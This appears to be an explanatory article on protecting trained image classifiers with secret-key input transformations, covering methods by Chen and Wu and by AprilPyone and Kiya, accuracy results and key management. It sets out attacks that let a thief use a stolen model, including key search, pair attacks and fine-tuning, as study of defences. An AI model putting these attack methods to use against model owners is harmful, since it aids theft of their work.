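# Key-based input transformation for protecting trained models, and the problem of managing the keys

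## What a keyed input transformation does

A keyed input transformation is a way to make a trained machine-learning model useless to people who copy it. The owner chooses a secret key, uses it to alter every input in the same way, such as by shuffling the pixels inside small squares of an image, and trains the model only on altered inputs. The finished model gives good answers to anyone who can make the same alteration and poor ones to everyone else, even if they have the whole model on their own computer.

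The technique responds to how easily a trained model can be copied and used. A trained model consists of a file of numbers, the weights, and a program that applies them, which is often public. Producing the weights can take days or weeks on specialised processors, but copying them is quick, and anyone with a copy can run it. Many owners have relied on watermarks, which are hidden marks in the weights or in the model's answers to special test inputs. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key from Unauthorized Access* (MaungMaung and Kiva, 2021) pointed out that a watermarked model works equally well for everyone, so a thief can use it without arousing suspicion. The watermark helps only once the owner has found a suspect model and wants to prove where it came from.

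### The method in symbols

Write x for a raw input, y for its correct label, K for the secret key and t for the transformation. The processed input is then t(x, K). The owner trains a model f on processed inputs and their labels, by an ordinary training procedure, and wants two things from the result:

- f(t(x, K)) = y for nearly all inputs;
- f(x) ≠ y, and f(t(x, K′)) ≠ y for any other key K′, for as many inputs as possible.

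A model with both properties is a protected model. MaungMaung and Kiva call these requirements usability and unusability. Under their definition of unusability, even a thief who retrains the stolen model with a forged key should end up with a much worse model.

The method works because a neural network learns weights that suit the arrangement of the numbers it receives in training. If the pixel in the top left corner of every square arrives in the bottom row, the weights come to fit that arrangement, and an image in its natural order has its values in the wrong places for those weights. The network needs no extra layers, and t can take as little computation as reordering pixels. The purpose of t is to control what the model can do with the input, so it doesn't have to hide the picture from a human viewer.

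In cryptography, as Barker and Barker (2025) define the term in *Recommendation for Key Management*, a key lets someone who knows it reproduce or reverse an operation, while someone without it cannot. Keys for protected models are less strict. MaungMaung and Kiya trained a pixel-shuffling model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a key that listed the new positions of 48 values. The model's accuracy was 92.58% with the right key, and swapping two entries of the key lowered it by only 1.79 percentage points on average. With a good cipher, one wrong bit in the key turns the whole message into noise. An attacker on a protected model can therefore benefit from a key that is nearly right, and can tell when a guess is getting closer.

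### Which protections survive a leak

People use the terms "key" and "encryption" for at least four different ways of protecting a model, which differ most in what happens after the weights leak.

A login or an API key (a password that a program sends with each request) controls who may use a service but does not change the model. Someone who copies the weights from the server can run the model without the service, so neither protects the model after a leak.

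Encrypting the weight file protects it in storage and in transit. A thief who takes only the encrypted file gets nothing from it, which is stronger protection than any protected model offers. But an ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, which leaves a usable copy in memory. Cai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AuthNet*, list system breaches, memory dumps and disgruntled insiders as ways such copies leak. A trusted execution environment, a part of a processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner, reduces this risk. But as Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, it protects only the place where the model runs and does nothing about a working copy outside.

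Input encryption is the method most easily confused with a keyed input transformation that protects the model. Fagan (2025) describes a recent example in *Keyed Chaotic Dynamics for Privacy-Preserving Neural Inference*. The user and the operator share a key. Each combines it with a public number that changes with every input, and uses the result to set up a chaotic system, a set of equations in which tiny differences at the start grow very large. The system's final state is used to produce a mask S, an array of the same shape as the input X. The user sends X + S, the operator computes the same S and subtracts it, and the network receives X unchanged. Fagan presents this as a way to keep inputs private and to ensure that only key holders get valid answers, though experimental validation is still under way. The scheme does not stop a thief from using a stolen model, because the network needs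 no retraining and its weights are those of an ordinary model. Anyone who copies them can skip the subtraction and feed in raw inputs.

A protected model processes the transformed input t(x, K) throughout and never restores x, so its weights depend on the key, as does any copy of them. This is the only one of the four arrangements that still restricts a thief who has the usable weights. Experiments have given mixed results on how much it restricts the thief.

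Wang and colleagues also distinguish keys that act on the data from keys that act on the weights. Their own system uses the second kind. It removes a small set of influential weights from the model and treats their positions and values as the key. A locked copy is useless if it leaks, but unlocking it restores the missing weights, and an attacker can then copy the resulting ordinary model from memory. This risk doesn't arise for a model that needs processed inputs, because it has no unlocked form.

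### What an attacker may hold

A claim that a scheme "resists attack" means little without a description of what the attacker had access to. Five types of access cover most cases.

| The attacker holds | How this can come about | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | An account with the service | Training a substitute model on the service's answers |
| Weights | Theft of a usable copy from a server or device | Running the model on raw inputs; trying keys blindly |
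| Weights and some labelled data | Theft, plus a public or purchased dataset | Searching for the key by watching the accuracy; a fine-tuning attack, which retrains the model to work without the original key |
| Raw and processed pairs | Recording inputs before and after the transformation | A pair attack, which works out the transformation by comparing the two |
| The key | Careless storage, a dishonest user, a compromised device | With the weights, everything an authorised user can do |

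An attacker may hold several of these at once, in different combinations. A customer with an ordinary account may collect pairs without seeing the weights, while someone who runs both the transformation and the model on a personal machine may hold all five. Queries deserve more attention than they usually get, because if the service applies t on the user's behalf, an attacker can send raw images, record the answers and train a substitute model on them. The transformation does not prevent this, since the substitute works without the key.

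Papers make different assumptions about what the attacker has. MaungMaung and Kiva allow the attacker the weights, a small part of the training data and full knowledge of the transformation apart from the key. Cai and colleagues also allow some processed inputs with their results, but assume that the key stays completely out of reach. They suggest keeping it in a confidential container, or separating the step that adds it from the model, but treat its protection as outside the scope of their study. Wang and colleagues likewise treat the hardware that stores and releases keys as trusted. These are reasonable limits for a paper, but they mean that good laboratory results depend on secure key storage that somebody still has to build.

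### Authorised and unauthorised accuracy

Two numbers summarise most experiments. Authorised accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with the right key. Subtracting it from the accuracy of an unprotected model trained in the same way gives the accuracy that authorised users lose. Unauthorised accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a wrong key or no key. Cai and colleagues tested six network designs and reported an average loss of 1.18% for authorised users and an average unauthorised accuracy of 22.03%.

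Whether 22% is low depends on how many classes the model chooses from. Blind guessing among C equally common classes is right 1/C of the time, which is 10% for ten classes and 0.1% for a thousand. If some classes are more common than others, always choosing the most common one is right more often than 1/C, so its accuracy becomes the baseline. Unauthorised accuracy well above the baseline shows that someone without the key can still get something useful from the weights. Cai and colleagues accept some excess because a model can beat chance and still be too inaccurate to use. That reasoning is fair if a thief wants to run the model as it stands, but weaker if the thief means to improve it, since accuracy above chance also helps guide a search for the key.

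"Without the key" can mean with a wrong key or with no key at all, and the two can give very different results. MaungMaung and Kiva tested a pixel-shuffling model on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. Accuracy was 72.41% with the right key, against 73.70% for an unprotected model. It averaged 13.06% over 1,000 random wrong keys, but was 32.98% on raw images, roughly 330 times the rate of guessing. Reporting only the wrong-key average would have hidden the higher accuracy available without any key. That average also understates the accuracy an attacker can get from wrong keys, because an attacker who tries a thousand will keep the best one.

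Random guessing is the wrong baseline for a fine-tuning attack, because the attacker is assumed to have labelled data and could have used it to train a new model without stealing anything. In another of MaungMaung and Kiva's experiments, on CIFAR-10, a thief retrained a protected model with a forged key and 10,000 labelled images, a fifth of the original training set, and reached 87.06% accuracy. They compared this with the 93.41% achieved with the right key and counted the shortfall as a sign of robustness. But the shortfall reflects both the protection and the thief's shortage of data. Separating these effects requires the accuracy of a fresh model trained on the same 10,000 images with the same computing budget. If the fresh model does as well as the stolen one, the stolen weights gave the thief no advantage and the protection succeeded, however high the stolen model's accuracy. If the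 fresh model does much worse, the thief benefited from the stolen weights, even though the stolen model never recovered its full accuracy. Where a suitable public model exists, the thief could fine-tune that instead, which makes the baseline higher still.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the life of a key

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy has captured a full description of everything but the key. Methods become known through manuals, employees and captured equipment, and a key is far easier to replace than a method. For a protected model, this means assuming that the attacker knows the form of t, its settings and the architecture of f. MaungMaung and Kiva's assumptions fit this principle well. Cai and colleagues follow it only in part. They assume the attacker knows that a protection exists, but they hide the check on the key in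 one layer of the network and say that its location "is generally not disclosed for security". Any security that comes from hiding the location is best left out when assessing the scheme.

If the protection depends entirely on the key, there must be too many possible keys for an attacker to try them all. Shuffling the 12 colour values in a square of 2 × 2 pixels allows 12!, or about 479 million, arrangements, which a computer can search. Squares of 4 × 4 pixels hold 48 values and allow 48!, or roughly 2 to the power of 203, arrangements, which is too many for any computer to try. But a large number of possible keys doesn't help if somebody leaves the key in a readable file. NIST, the US standards institute, compares cryptographic keys to the combination of a safe, because even the strongest safe gives no protection against a burglar who has the combination.

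NIST's guidance on key management is Special Publication 800-57, written for US government agencies but open to anyone. The latest final version of its first part in NIST's *Key Management* catalogue, which has entries up to April 2026, is revision 5, from May 2020. NIST released a draft of revision 6, by Barker and Barker, in December 2025 for comment until February 2026. The draft covers the generation, storage, distribution, use, replacement, revocation and destruction of keys. Barker and Barker had ciphers and digital signatures in mind, and some of these stages apply to protected models better than others.

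As with other cryptographic keys, these keys should come from an approved source of randomness inside a tested cryptographic module. MaungMaung and Kiva generated theirs with the random number generator of a common machine-learning library, using the seed 42. This is harmless in an experiment but would be a serious fault in a product. The seed is a 64-bit number, so an attacker who knows the generator can search at most 2^64 seeds instead of the far larger number of possible arrangements.

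The same practices for storing, distributing and using keys apply whatever the keys are for. A stored key needs encryption or physical protection, and the owner should keep an inventory of who holds which key, normally without the secret keys themselves. Barker and Barker allow keys to be distributed automatically, under another key that the recipient already has, or by hand with suitable safeguards. They also describe splitting a key into shares that travel separately, so that a person with one share fewer than required learns nothing about the key except perhaps its length. A key in use expires after a fixed period, called its cryptoperiod, and the owner can suspend it during an investigation.

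Key rotation is harder to apply to protected models. Barker and Barker distinguish re-keying, in which the new key is independent of the old one, from key update, which computes the new key from the old. They forbid key update in federal systems because an attacker who learns one key and the update method can compute all later keys. Re-keying a cipher takes little work because its program stays the same. A protected model's weights have adapted to K, so a new key requires new weights, which the owner must then deliver to every place where the model runs.

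Revocation ends the use of a key before its planned expiry, for instance when an employee leaves or a device goes missing. Everyone who shares the key must be told, often through a list of compromised keys, and this only works if they check the list and stop relying on the key. A thief who has the weights and the key has no reason to do so, and the stolen copy keeps working. Cutting off one honest user is also awkward if all users share a single key K, because everyone else then needs a new one.

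Destroying a secret key means removing every copy so that nobody can recover it. Simple deletion may not be enough. Barker and Barker warn that keys held in memory for a long time can leave traces in the hardware. Destroying a protected model's key K also disables every legitimate copy of the model that depends on it, so the owner has to keep the key for as long as the model is in service.

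## A secret perturbation on every image (2018)

Chen and Wu (2018), at the University of Maryland, proposed an early scheme of this kind in *Protect Your Deep Neural Networks from Piracy*. It adds a faint secret pattern to every image and trains the network to classify images correctly with the pattern and wrongly without it. Most of the detail is in their later US patent application, *Anti-piracy Framework For Deep Neural Networks* (Wu and Chen, 2020, number 2020/0184036).

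The idea came from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Chen and Wu reversed this effect, so that their network classifies altered images correctly and misclassifies untouched ones.

Their system has two parts: a small transform module that adds the pattern, and a much larger network that classifies the result. Because the secret is in the module, the owner can concentrate on protecting the module, for instance with a trusted execution environment, and run the network on ordinary hardware. Wu and Chen also considered encrypting the network's weights, but judged that this would take a lot of computation because there are so many of them.

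### The loss

Training adjusts a network to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. Let q(y | x) be the probability that the network gives to class y when it receives x, and shorten t(x, K), the processed input, to t(x). The loss for one image is then

E = α · [−log q(y | t(x))] + β · q(y | x) + γ · ‖t(x) − x‖

The α term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier, computed on the processed input. It is close to zero when the network gives the right class a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

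The β term penalises the network for classifying the raw input correctly. It is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, so it ranges from 0, when the network gives that class zero probability, to 1.

The γ term measures the size of the pattern. A large change to the images would give the network a different task from the one its architecture was designed for, which could lower accuracy. A small change also leaves the images looking normal, so people can store and share them like any others. Wu and Chen set α and β to 1 and γ to 0.01.

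Every training image passes through the network twice, once raw and once processed, which roughly doubles the computation. The owner also has to train from scratch, which *AdvParams* (2021) cites as a drawback of Chen and Wu's method. The rival scheme in *AdvParams* changes a few weights of a model that is already trained.

### Three kinds of pattern

In the fixed version, the owner draws one random pattern before training and adds it to every image. Each pixel changes by −0.1, 0 or +0.1, with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. On greyscale images with values from 0 to 1, this shifts the affected pixels by a tenth of the full range. The γ term has no effect here because the size of the pattern never changes.

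The learned version also uses one pattern for all images, but training adjusts the pattern together with the network's weights.

In the generated version, a second, very small neural network g computes a separate pattern for each image, so that t(x) = x + g(x). It has one layer of 5 × 5 filters and one layer that combines their outputs. Wu and Chen used 16 filters for greyscale images, which gives g only about 430 weights, and 64 filters for colour images. The 64-filter version needs about an eighth as many multiplications as ResNet-20, the 20-layer classifier it was used with. A fixed or learned pattern requires one addition per pixel value.

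The secret key in these versions is the pattern itself or the weights of g. No version has a separate number that a user could type in or an owner could replace.

### Accuracy with and without the module

Wu and Chen tested the scheme on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, each with ten classes. The table gives authorised accuracy, with accuracy on raw inputs in brackets.

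| Dataset and network | Unprotected | Fixed | Learned | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 99.12% | 99.24% (0.24%) | 99.18% (0.10%) | 99.23% (0.23%) |
| Fashion-MNIST, simple network | 91.80% | 91.88% (1.09%) | 92.06% (2.18%) | 91.82% (2.76%) |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | 92.63% | 91.65% (0.63%) | 92.56% (0.65%) | 92.55% (1.55%) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 90.74% | 89.73% (0.52%) | 90.58% (0.86%) | 90.61% (0.78%) |

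With generated patterns, authorised users lose at most 0.13 percentage points of accuracy. The fixed pattern lowers accuracy by about one point on both ResNet-20 models, perhaps because a pattern chosen without regard to the network can suit it badly.

A later test by other researchers was less favourable. AprilPyone and Kiya (2021), the same two researchers as MaungMaung and Kiya, re-implemented the scheme on CIFAR-10 in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps*, with a different network and their own training settings. Authorised accuracy was 92.89%, against 95.45% for an unprotected model, and accuracy on raw inputs was 14.21%. The tiny loss of accuracy for authorised users and the near-zero accuracy for everyone else therefore depend on how the owner trains the model.

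### Guessing the pattern

Wu and Chen ran their attacks on the ResNet-20 models for Fashion-MNIST. The simplest thief copies the network and feeds it raw images, which gives the poor results shown in the table. A better-informed thief knows how the owner generates fixed patterns, including the strength and the probabilities, and tries random patterns generated the same way.

These guesses worked well. They gave an average accuracy of 66.23% and a best of 78.96% against the fixed version, and an average of 55.37% and a best of 79.42% against the learned version.

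The loss probably explains this, because it penalises right answers on clean images but not on images with some other pattern. The network could satisfy it by learning to separate clean images from speckled ones, and then almost any speckle would work. The number of possible patterns can't be the explanation, since a fixed pattern for a 28 × 28 image contains about 1,075 bits of randomness, far more than anyone could search. A typical guess isn't close to the secret pattern either, because where both change a pixel, they change it in the same direction only half the time. Accepting other patterns is a serious failure by Kerckhoffs's principle, because most of the protection disappears once the attacker knows the method.

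Random guesses reached at most 4.95% against the generated version. But every part of the system is differentiable, so a thief with the weights and some labelled images could calculate how a small change to the pattern would alter the result, and improve the pattern step by step, much as training improves weights. Wu and Chen did not try this. *Authority Backdoor* (2025), which describes a later scheme with a hardware-bound trigger, tests an adaptive attack, and the model needed special hardening to hold the attacker to 9.25%.

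### The pair attack

Wu and Chen's most capable attacker has recorded some images both before and after they pass through the module. If the module adds the same pattern P to every image, one such pair is enough:

t(x) = x + P, so P = t(x) − x

Suppose a pixel is 0.50 in the raw image and 0.60 in the processed one. The pattern adds 0.10 there in every image, so the attacker can turn 0.32 in a new picture into 0.42, and do the same for every other pixel. If the module cuts off values outside the permitted range, a few pixels may come out wrong, but more image pairs would correct them. The fixed and learned versions both fail this way, as Wu and Chen acknowledge. Pixel shuffling is vulnerable to a similar comparison, which shows where each pixel went.

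With generated patterns, subtraction gives only g(x), the pattern for that one image, so the attacker has to reconstruct g. Wu and Chen assumed that the attacker knows g's structure but not its weights, and trained a copy of g to reproduce the processed images from the raw ones.

| Pairs used (share of training set) | Average accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw inputs) | 1.55% | – |
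| 6,000 (10%) | 75.05% | 82.11% |
| 30,000 (50%) | 76.31% | 84.17% |
| 60,000 (100%) | 77.24% | 86.00% |

Authorised accuracy was 92.55%. Wu and Chen took the gap of more than five points as evidence of resistance, since researchers often regard a one-point improvement as significant. That standard is reasonable for comparing new classifiers, but not for judging how useful a stolen copy is. At 86.00%, the thief's copy makes nearly twice as many mistakes as the authorised model, which would matter in a medical product but much less in an application that sorts photographs of clothes.

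Using ten times as many pairs also made little difference, raising the average by only 2.19 points. This suggests that 6,000 pairs were already more than the attacker needed, which is plausible because the module has about 430 weights and each pair supplies 784 pixel values to fit them to. Wu and Chen didn't test fewer than 6,000 pairs, so their results don't show how few would be enough. The attacker needs only a handful of labels, to pick the best of several copies.

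A more complex module can be harder to imitate. *IDEA* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to embed a user's key invisibly in each image, changing each image differently. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 5,000 pairs reached 56.84% accuracy, against 93.15% for authorised users. That is much better protection than Wu and Chen's module gave, though on a different dataset. But the same attack reached only 16.06% with 3,000 pairs, so accuracy was still rising steeply when the experiment stopped.

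### Does accuracy near 1% mean safety?

A directly copied model reaches roughly 1% accuracy on raw inputs, while blind guessing would reach 10%. A network can be wrong on more than 99% of images only if its answers depend on the correct class, so it must still recognise that class in some form. The low accuracy therefore doesn't show that the copied model is useless, although Wu and Chen treated it as a sign of this.

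Wu and Chen did not test how much of this information a thief can extract, so what follows is an inference from the loss. A thief who sees only the network's top answer gains little. On CIFAR-10, the generated version's top answer is wrong 99.22% of the time, so the thief can discard it and guess among the other nine classes, which gives an accuracy of about 11%.

A thief who has the weights can see all ten class probabilities. The β term pushes the probability of the right class towards zero but does not directly constrain how the rest is divided among the other nine. The right class may therefore be the one with the lowest probability, and a thief who always picks that class could turn a model with 1% accuracy into a useful classifier.

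This might not work well. The β term's effect on the right class weakens as that class's probability approaches zero, so training may leave several classes with tiny probabilities in no particular order. If so, the thief could still use a small labelled set to learn which output patterns go with which class.

Xu and colleagues describe a simpler case of the same weakness. A scheme called SSAT trains its network to give raw images the next label in the list instead of the right one. Anyone who compares a few predictions with known labels can spot the rule and undo it by moving each prediction back one place, even though the network's 0.60% accuracy on raw CIFAR-10 images looks excellent by Wu and Chen's standard.

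Wu and Chen offered another version of the β term that largely avoids the problem. It replaces q(y | x) with the negative entropy of the network's output on the raw input:

Σ q(i | x) · log q(i | x), summed over all classes i

(The application prints this with the probabilities for the processed input, which would make the network unsure on authorised images, so they must have meant the raw input.) The sum is smallest when every class has the same probability, here 10%. There is then no least likely label to reveal information. Accuracy on raw inputs should be around 10%, which looks worse than 1% but reveals less. Wu and Chen's reported results all use the original β term, so they don't test this version.

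In *Security Enhancement and Bias Mitigation for Emerging Sensing and Learning Systems*, a doctoral dissertation supervised by Wu, Chen (2021) replaced the original penalty with one meant to bring the class probabilities closer together. With additive patterns, accuracy on raw CIFAR-10 images was 11.21% for a simple network and 13.92% for a 56-layer one, close to guessing, as expected. On CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, it was 17.88%, about 18 times the rate of guessing. The new penalty removes the incentive to single out the right class, but training does not always make the outputs even. The penalty also acts only on the final output, so the network's earlier layers may still contain features that help a thief retrain it.

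### A sealed camera and a replaceable key

Wu and Chen proposed two defenses against the pair attack. One was to build the module into a camera that never releases the raw image. Its owner would get only processed pictures, and the owner of an ordinary camera would get only raw ones, so neither could easily collect matching pairs. They suggested this for sensitive uses such as biometric identification and health analysis, where it would also stop people from running the network on any picture they found.

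They described the camera but reported no tests of one, and sealing it may not be enough to keep the pattern secret. An attacker who photographs an evenly lit blank wall knows roughly what the raw image looks like, so a fixed or learned pattern should be visible in the photograph. For generated patterns, the attacker could photograph the same printed pictures from the same spot with a sealed camera and an ordinary one. The two images would not match exactly, and nobody has shown whether such approximate pairs would be enough. *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away* (2021) suggests something related, using a custom scratch on the camera's lens as the secret. The device would then hold no raw image to steal, although the attacker could use the blank wall test on a scratch too.

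Wu and Chen also proposed an explicit key, a number of 32 to 256 bits that would control how the module generates its patterns. They wrote that it could be "revocable and replaceable without a complete rerun of the DNN training", and that one network might serve many cameras with a set of keys. They gave no procedure for replacing a key and reported no experiment.

Chen's dissertation adds an explicit key. The key seeds a random number generator, which fills a small neural network with weights of −1, 0 or 1, and that network computes the pattern for each image. Chen also corrected the gap in the 2018 loss by penalising right answers on images processed with wrong keys and on images from an imitation module trained on pairs. For the 56-layer network on CIFAR-10, accuracy with the right key was 92.02%, against 92.71% without protection. The best of 10,000 wrong keys gave 59.05%, and a pair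 attack with a tenth of the training set gave 42.07%. The simple network was less well protected, as its best wrong key reached 76.09%, only 6.5 points below the right one.

None of the 10,000 guesses matched the right key, and Chen concluded from this that fewer than one key in 100 million would. But 10,000 random trials without a success show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, so an attacker who could test keys quickly might still find a good one.

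Chen trained each network to work with a single key and penalised it for working with any other. This makes it harder to change keys without retraining, because the network was trained not to work with the replacement key.

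## Shuffling and inverting pixels in blocks

Chen and Wu trained their networks to classify processed images correctly and raw ones incorrectly. MaungMaung AprilPyone and Hitoshi Kiya, at Tokyo Metropolitan University, dropped the second requirement. They trained an ordinary network with an ordinary loss on images whose pixels they had rearranged with a secret key, and relied on the mismatch between raw images and the trained weights to stop people without the key from using the model. The key is an explicit list of numbers, separate from the model. *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) tested pixel shuffling on CIFAR-10. MaungMaung and Kiya (2021) added two transformations and larger datasets.

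### From hiding pictures to controlling a model

*An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to encryption-then-compression, a way of sending private pictures through a social network that recompresses every upload. The sender cuts the picture into blocks, shuffles them, rotates or mirrors each one, inverts the brightness of some and swaps their colour channels. With blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, JPEG compresses the scrambled picture almost as well as the original.

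Researchers then found that a network could learn directly from scrambled pictures, which would let a cloud server classify images that nobody there could recognise. This technique, called learnable image encryption, is meant to protect privacy, and some recent work on it has moved away from fixed keys. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation without Key Management* (2026) describes a model that accepts images scrambled with a new key each time, so that a leaked key exposes little. Such a model can't control access, because anyone can make up a key that works.

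The idea of tying a model to one key came from work on adversarial examples. To calculate which tiny change will fool a network, an attacker must know how the network processes its input. Taran and colleagues hid this by shuffling all the pixels of every image with a secret key. The defence worked on small greyscale pictures, but it scattered neighbouring pixels across the whole image, and image networks depend on local patterns. Maung Maung's doctoral thesis, *A Study on Defense Against Adversarial Examples and Unauthorized Access* (2022), reports that the defence had 65.16% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

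AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, shuffled pixels only within small blocks and left the blocks in place. With 4 × 4 blocks, accuracy on ordinary images rose to 91.84%. Their best version correctly classified 92.30% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 91.48% of images altered by a standard attack. The model protection scheme uses the same transformations, but its key has to stop a thief from using the model at all.

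### The algorithm

The transformation has four steps:

1. Cut the image into square tiles, M pixels on a side. A 32 × 32 image with M = 4 gives 64 tiles.
2. Write the values of each tile in a row. A colour pixel has three values, so each row has n = 3M² of them, or 48 for M = 4.
3. Transform every row with the same key.
4. Fold each row back into a tile and return the tile to its original place.

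During training, the owner makes any random crops and mirror images before these steps, so that the key always lines up with the tiles.

Write x(k) for the value in position k of a row and x′(k) for the value there afterwards. Pixel shuffling uses a key α that lists the numbers from 1 to n in random order:

x′(α(k)) = x(k)

The value in position k moves to position α(k). The shuffle treats the three colour values of a pixel separately, so a red value can end up in the blue channel of another pixel. In MaungMaung and Kiva's pseudocode, position k instead receives the value from position α(k). The two conventions are equally secure, but a key made for one will usually fail with the other.

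Negative/positive transformation, or inversion, turns some values into their photographic negatives. Its key β has one random bit for each position:

x′(k) = x(k) if β(k) = 0, and 255 − x(k) if β(k) = 1

FFX, the third transformation, is a format-preserving cipher, which means that it encrypts a number into another number of the same form. Here it turns a three-digit number into another three-digit number under a password. A key γ, again one bit for each position, determines which values it encrypts:

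x′(k) = x(k) if γ(k) = 0, and Enc(x(k), password) if γ(k) = 1

The encrypted values can be as high as 999, so the program then divides each value by the largest one to return them to a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a greyscale tile of 2 × 2 pixels has the values 10, 200 in its top row and 60, 120 in its bottom row. The FFX outputs below are invented for the example.

| Transformation | Key | Row before | Row after |
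|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | α = 3, 1, 4, 2 | 10, 200, 60, 120 | 200, 120, 10, 60 |
| Inversion | β = 1, 0, 0, 1 | 10, 200, 60, 120 | 245, 200, 60, 135 |
| FFX, if 200 becomes 731 and 120 becomes 48 | γ = 0, 1, 0, 1 | 10, 200, 60, 120 | 10, 731, 60, 48 |
| Shuffling, then inversion | α and β as above | 10, 200, 60, 120 | 55, 120, 10, 195 |

Inversion keeps similar values similar. For example, 120 and 121 become 135 and 134. But FFX can send 120 and 121 to opposite ends of the scale. With a fixed password, it uses the same table of 256 arbitrary substitutions for every image. MaungMaung and Kiya say that the encrypted values give the network almost no information, so it has to rely mainly on the unencrypted positions.

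Using one key for all tiles gives the network a regular pattern to learn. Ranke, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, tested this by training a network to reassemble jigsaw puzzles cut from transformed images. The network could solve the puzzles when every tile had the same shuffle. When each tile had its own random shuffle, accuracy approached chance once the tiles were as large as the puzzle pieces. Networks trained with one key also fell towards chance when tested with another, so they had learned regularities of the key as well as of the pictures. This weakens privacy because the processed images carry traces of the key, but the network's dependence on the key also lets an owner control access to the model.

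### How many keys there are

A row of n values has n! possible shuffles and 2ⁿ possible inversion keys. FFX has the same number of keys as inversion if the attacker knows the password. For colour images this gives:

| Block size M | Values per tile | Shuffling keys | Inversion keys | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12!, or 479,001,600 (29 bits) | 4,096 (12 bits) | 41 bits |
| 4 | 48 | 48! (203 bits) | 2⁴⁸ (48 bits) | 251 bits |
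| 8 | 192 | 192! (1,184 bits) | 2¹⁹² (192 bits) | 1,376 bits |
| 16 | 768 | 768! (6,259 bits) | 2⁷⁶⁸ (768 bits) | 7,027 bits |

An attacker who could test a thousand keys a second would try every inversion key for M = 2 in about four seconds and every shuffling key in five and a half days. Trying every inversion key for M = 4 would take about 8,900 years on one such machine, but less than a year on 10,000 machines. Ranke and colleagues give 2¹²⁸ keys as the usual target in image encryption. Shuffling exceeds that number at M = 4, while inversion alone requires M = 8.

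The earlier defence had fewer keys because it inverted or encrypted exactly half the positions in each tile. This gives 924 inversion keys at M = 2 and about 2⁴⁵ at M = 4. Maung Maung notes that the model protection scheme instead lets each position vary independently.

These counts hold only if every key is equally likely. In the earlier defence, AprilPyone and Kiya defined the secret key as the seed of a random number generator, which produces the list. The owner then has only one short number to store, but the seed limits security in the same way as the seed of 42 in the later experiments. A 64-bit seed reduces a shuffle for M = 4 from 203 bits to at most 64. A product could keep the convenience of a seed by using a random one of 128 bits or more with a cryptographic generator.

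A large key space protects only against blind guessing, not against an attacker who uses labelled images to improve a key step by step.

### Accuracy with the right key, a wrong key and no key

MaungMaung and Kiva trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. For ImageNet, they started with a pre-trained 50-layer network and trained it for another 15 passes on processed images. The wrong-key figures are averages over 1,000 random keys. Unprotected models reached 95.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.70% on ImageNet.

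| M | Transformation | CIFAR-10: right key | Wrong key | Raw | ImageNet: right key | Wrong key | Raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Shuffling | 94.76% | 36.36% | 31.43% | 73.00% | 46.57% | 40.35% |
| 2 | Inversion | 95.32% | 18.44% | 13.91% | 73.04% | 6.53% | 0.98% |
| 2 | FFX | 93.80% | 15.69% | 38.84% | 72.43% | 0.12% | 0.23% |
| 2 | Shuffling + inversion | 94.50% | 20.65% | 11.79% | 72.90% | 4.87% | 1.12% |
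| 4 | Shuffling | 92.58% | 20.23% | 27.77% | 72.41% | 13.06% | 32.98% |
| 4 | Inversion | 93.41% | 12.67% | 12.17% | 72.63% | 0.68% | 0.36% |
| 4 | FFX | 92.29% | 18.38% | 37.06% | 72.17% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 4 | Shuffling + inversion | 92.37% | 12.11% | 12.35% | 72.15% | 0.21% | 0.25% |
| 8 | Shuffling | 86.40% | 17.00% | 14.42% | 70.85% | 1.25% | 11.74% |
| 8 | Inversion | 91.54% | 71.35% | 79.51% | 71.83% | 0.26% | 0.12% |
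| 8 | FFX | 92.00% | 47.07% | 37.25% | 71.46% | 0.30% | 0.09% |
| 8 | Shuffling + inversion | 86.47% | 12.16% | 14.75% | 71.14% | 0.19% | 0.86% |
| 16 | Shuffling | 77.24% | 10.57% | 13.36% | 67.03% | 0.23% | 4.22% |
| 16 | Inversion | 92.68% | 88.27% | 89.00% | 70.19% | 0.97% | 5.52% |
| 16 | FFX | 91.38% | 72.91% | 29.35% | 69.24% | 2.07% | 0.14% |
| 16 | Shuffling + inversion | 77.52% | 10.66% | 11.70% | 67.50% | 0.11% | 0.18% |

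With inversion at M = 4, authorised users lose only 2.04 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1.07 on ImageNet, and accuracy without the right key is close to the 10% and 0.1% expected from guessing. The loss is larger on CIFAR-100, where the same setting lowers accuracy from 77.67% to 73.11%.

Shuffling at M = 2 protects ImageNet models poorly. A random wrong key gives 46.57% accuracy, nearly two-thirds of what the authorised key gives. This is probably because neighbouring pixels in a large photograph are almost the same, so rearranging a 2 × 2 block changes little except the colours. Larger blocks contain more varied pixels, and wrong-key accuracy falls to 13.06% at M = 4 and 1.25% at M = 8.

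Inversion has the opposite problem. On CIFAR-10 at M = 16 there are 2⁷⁶⁸ keys, but almost any of them works well. The average wrong key gives 88.27% accuracy, only 4.41 points below the right one. A thief who uses no key does slightly better, at 89.00%.

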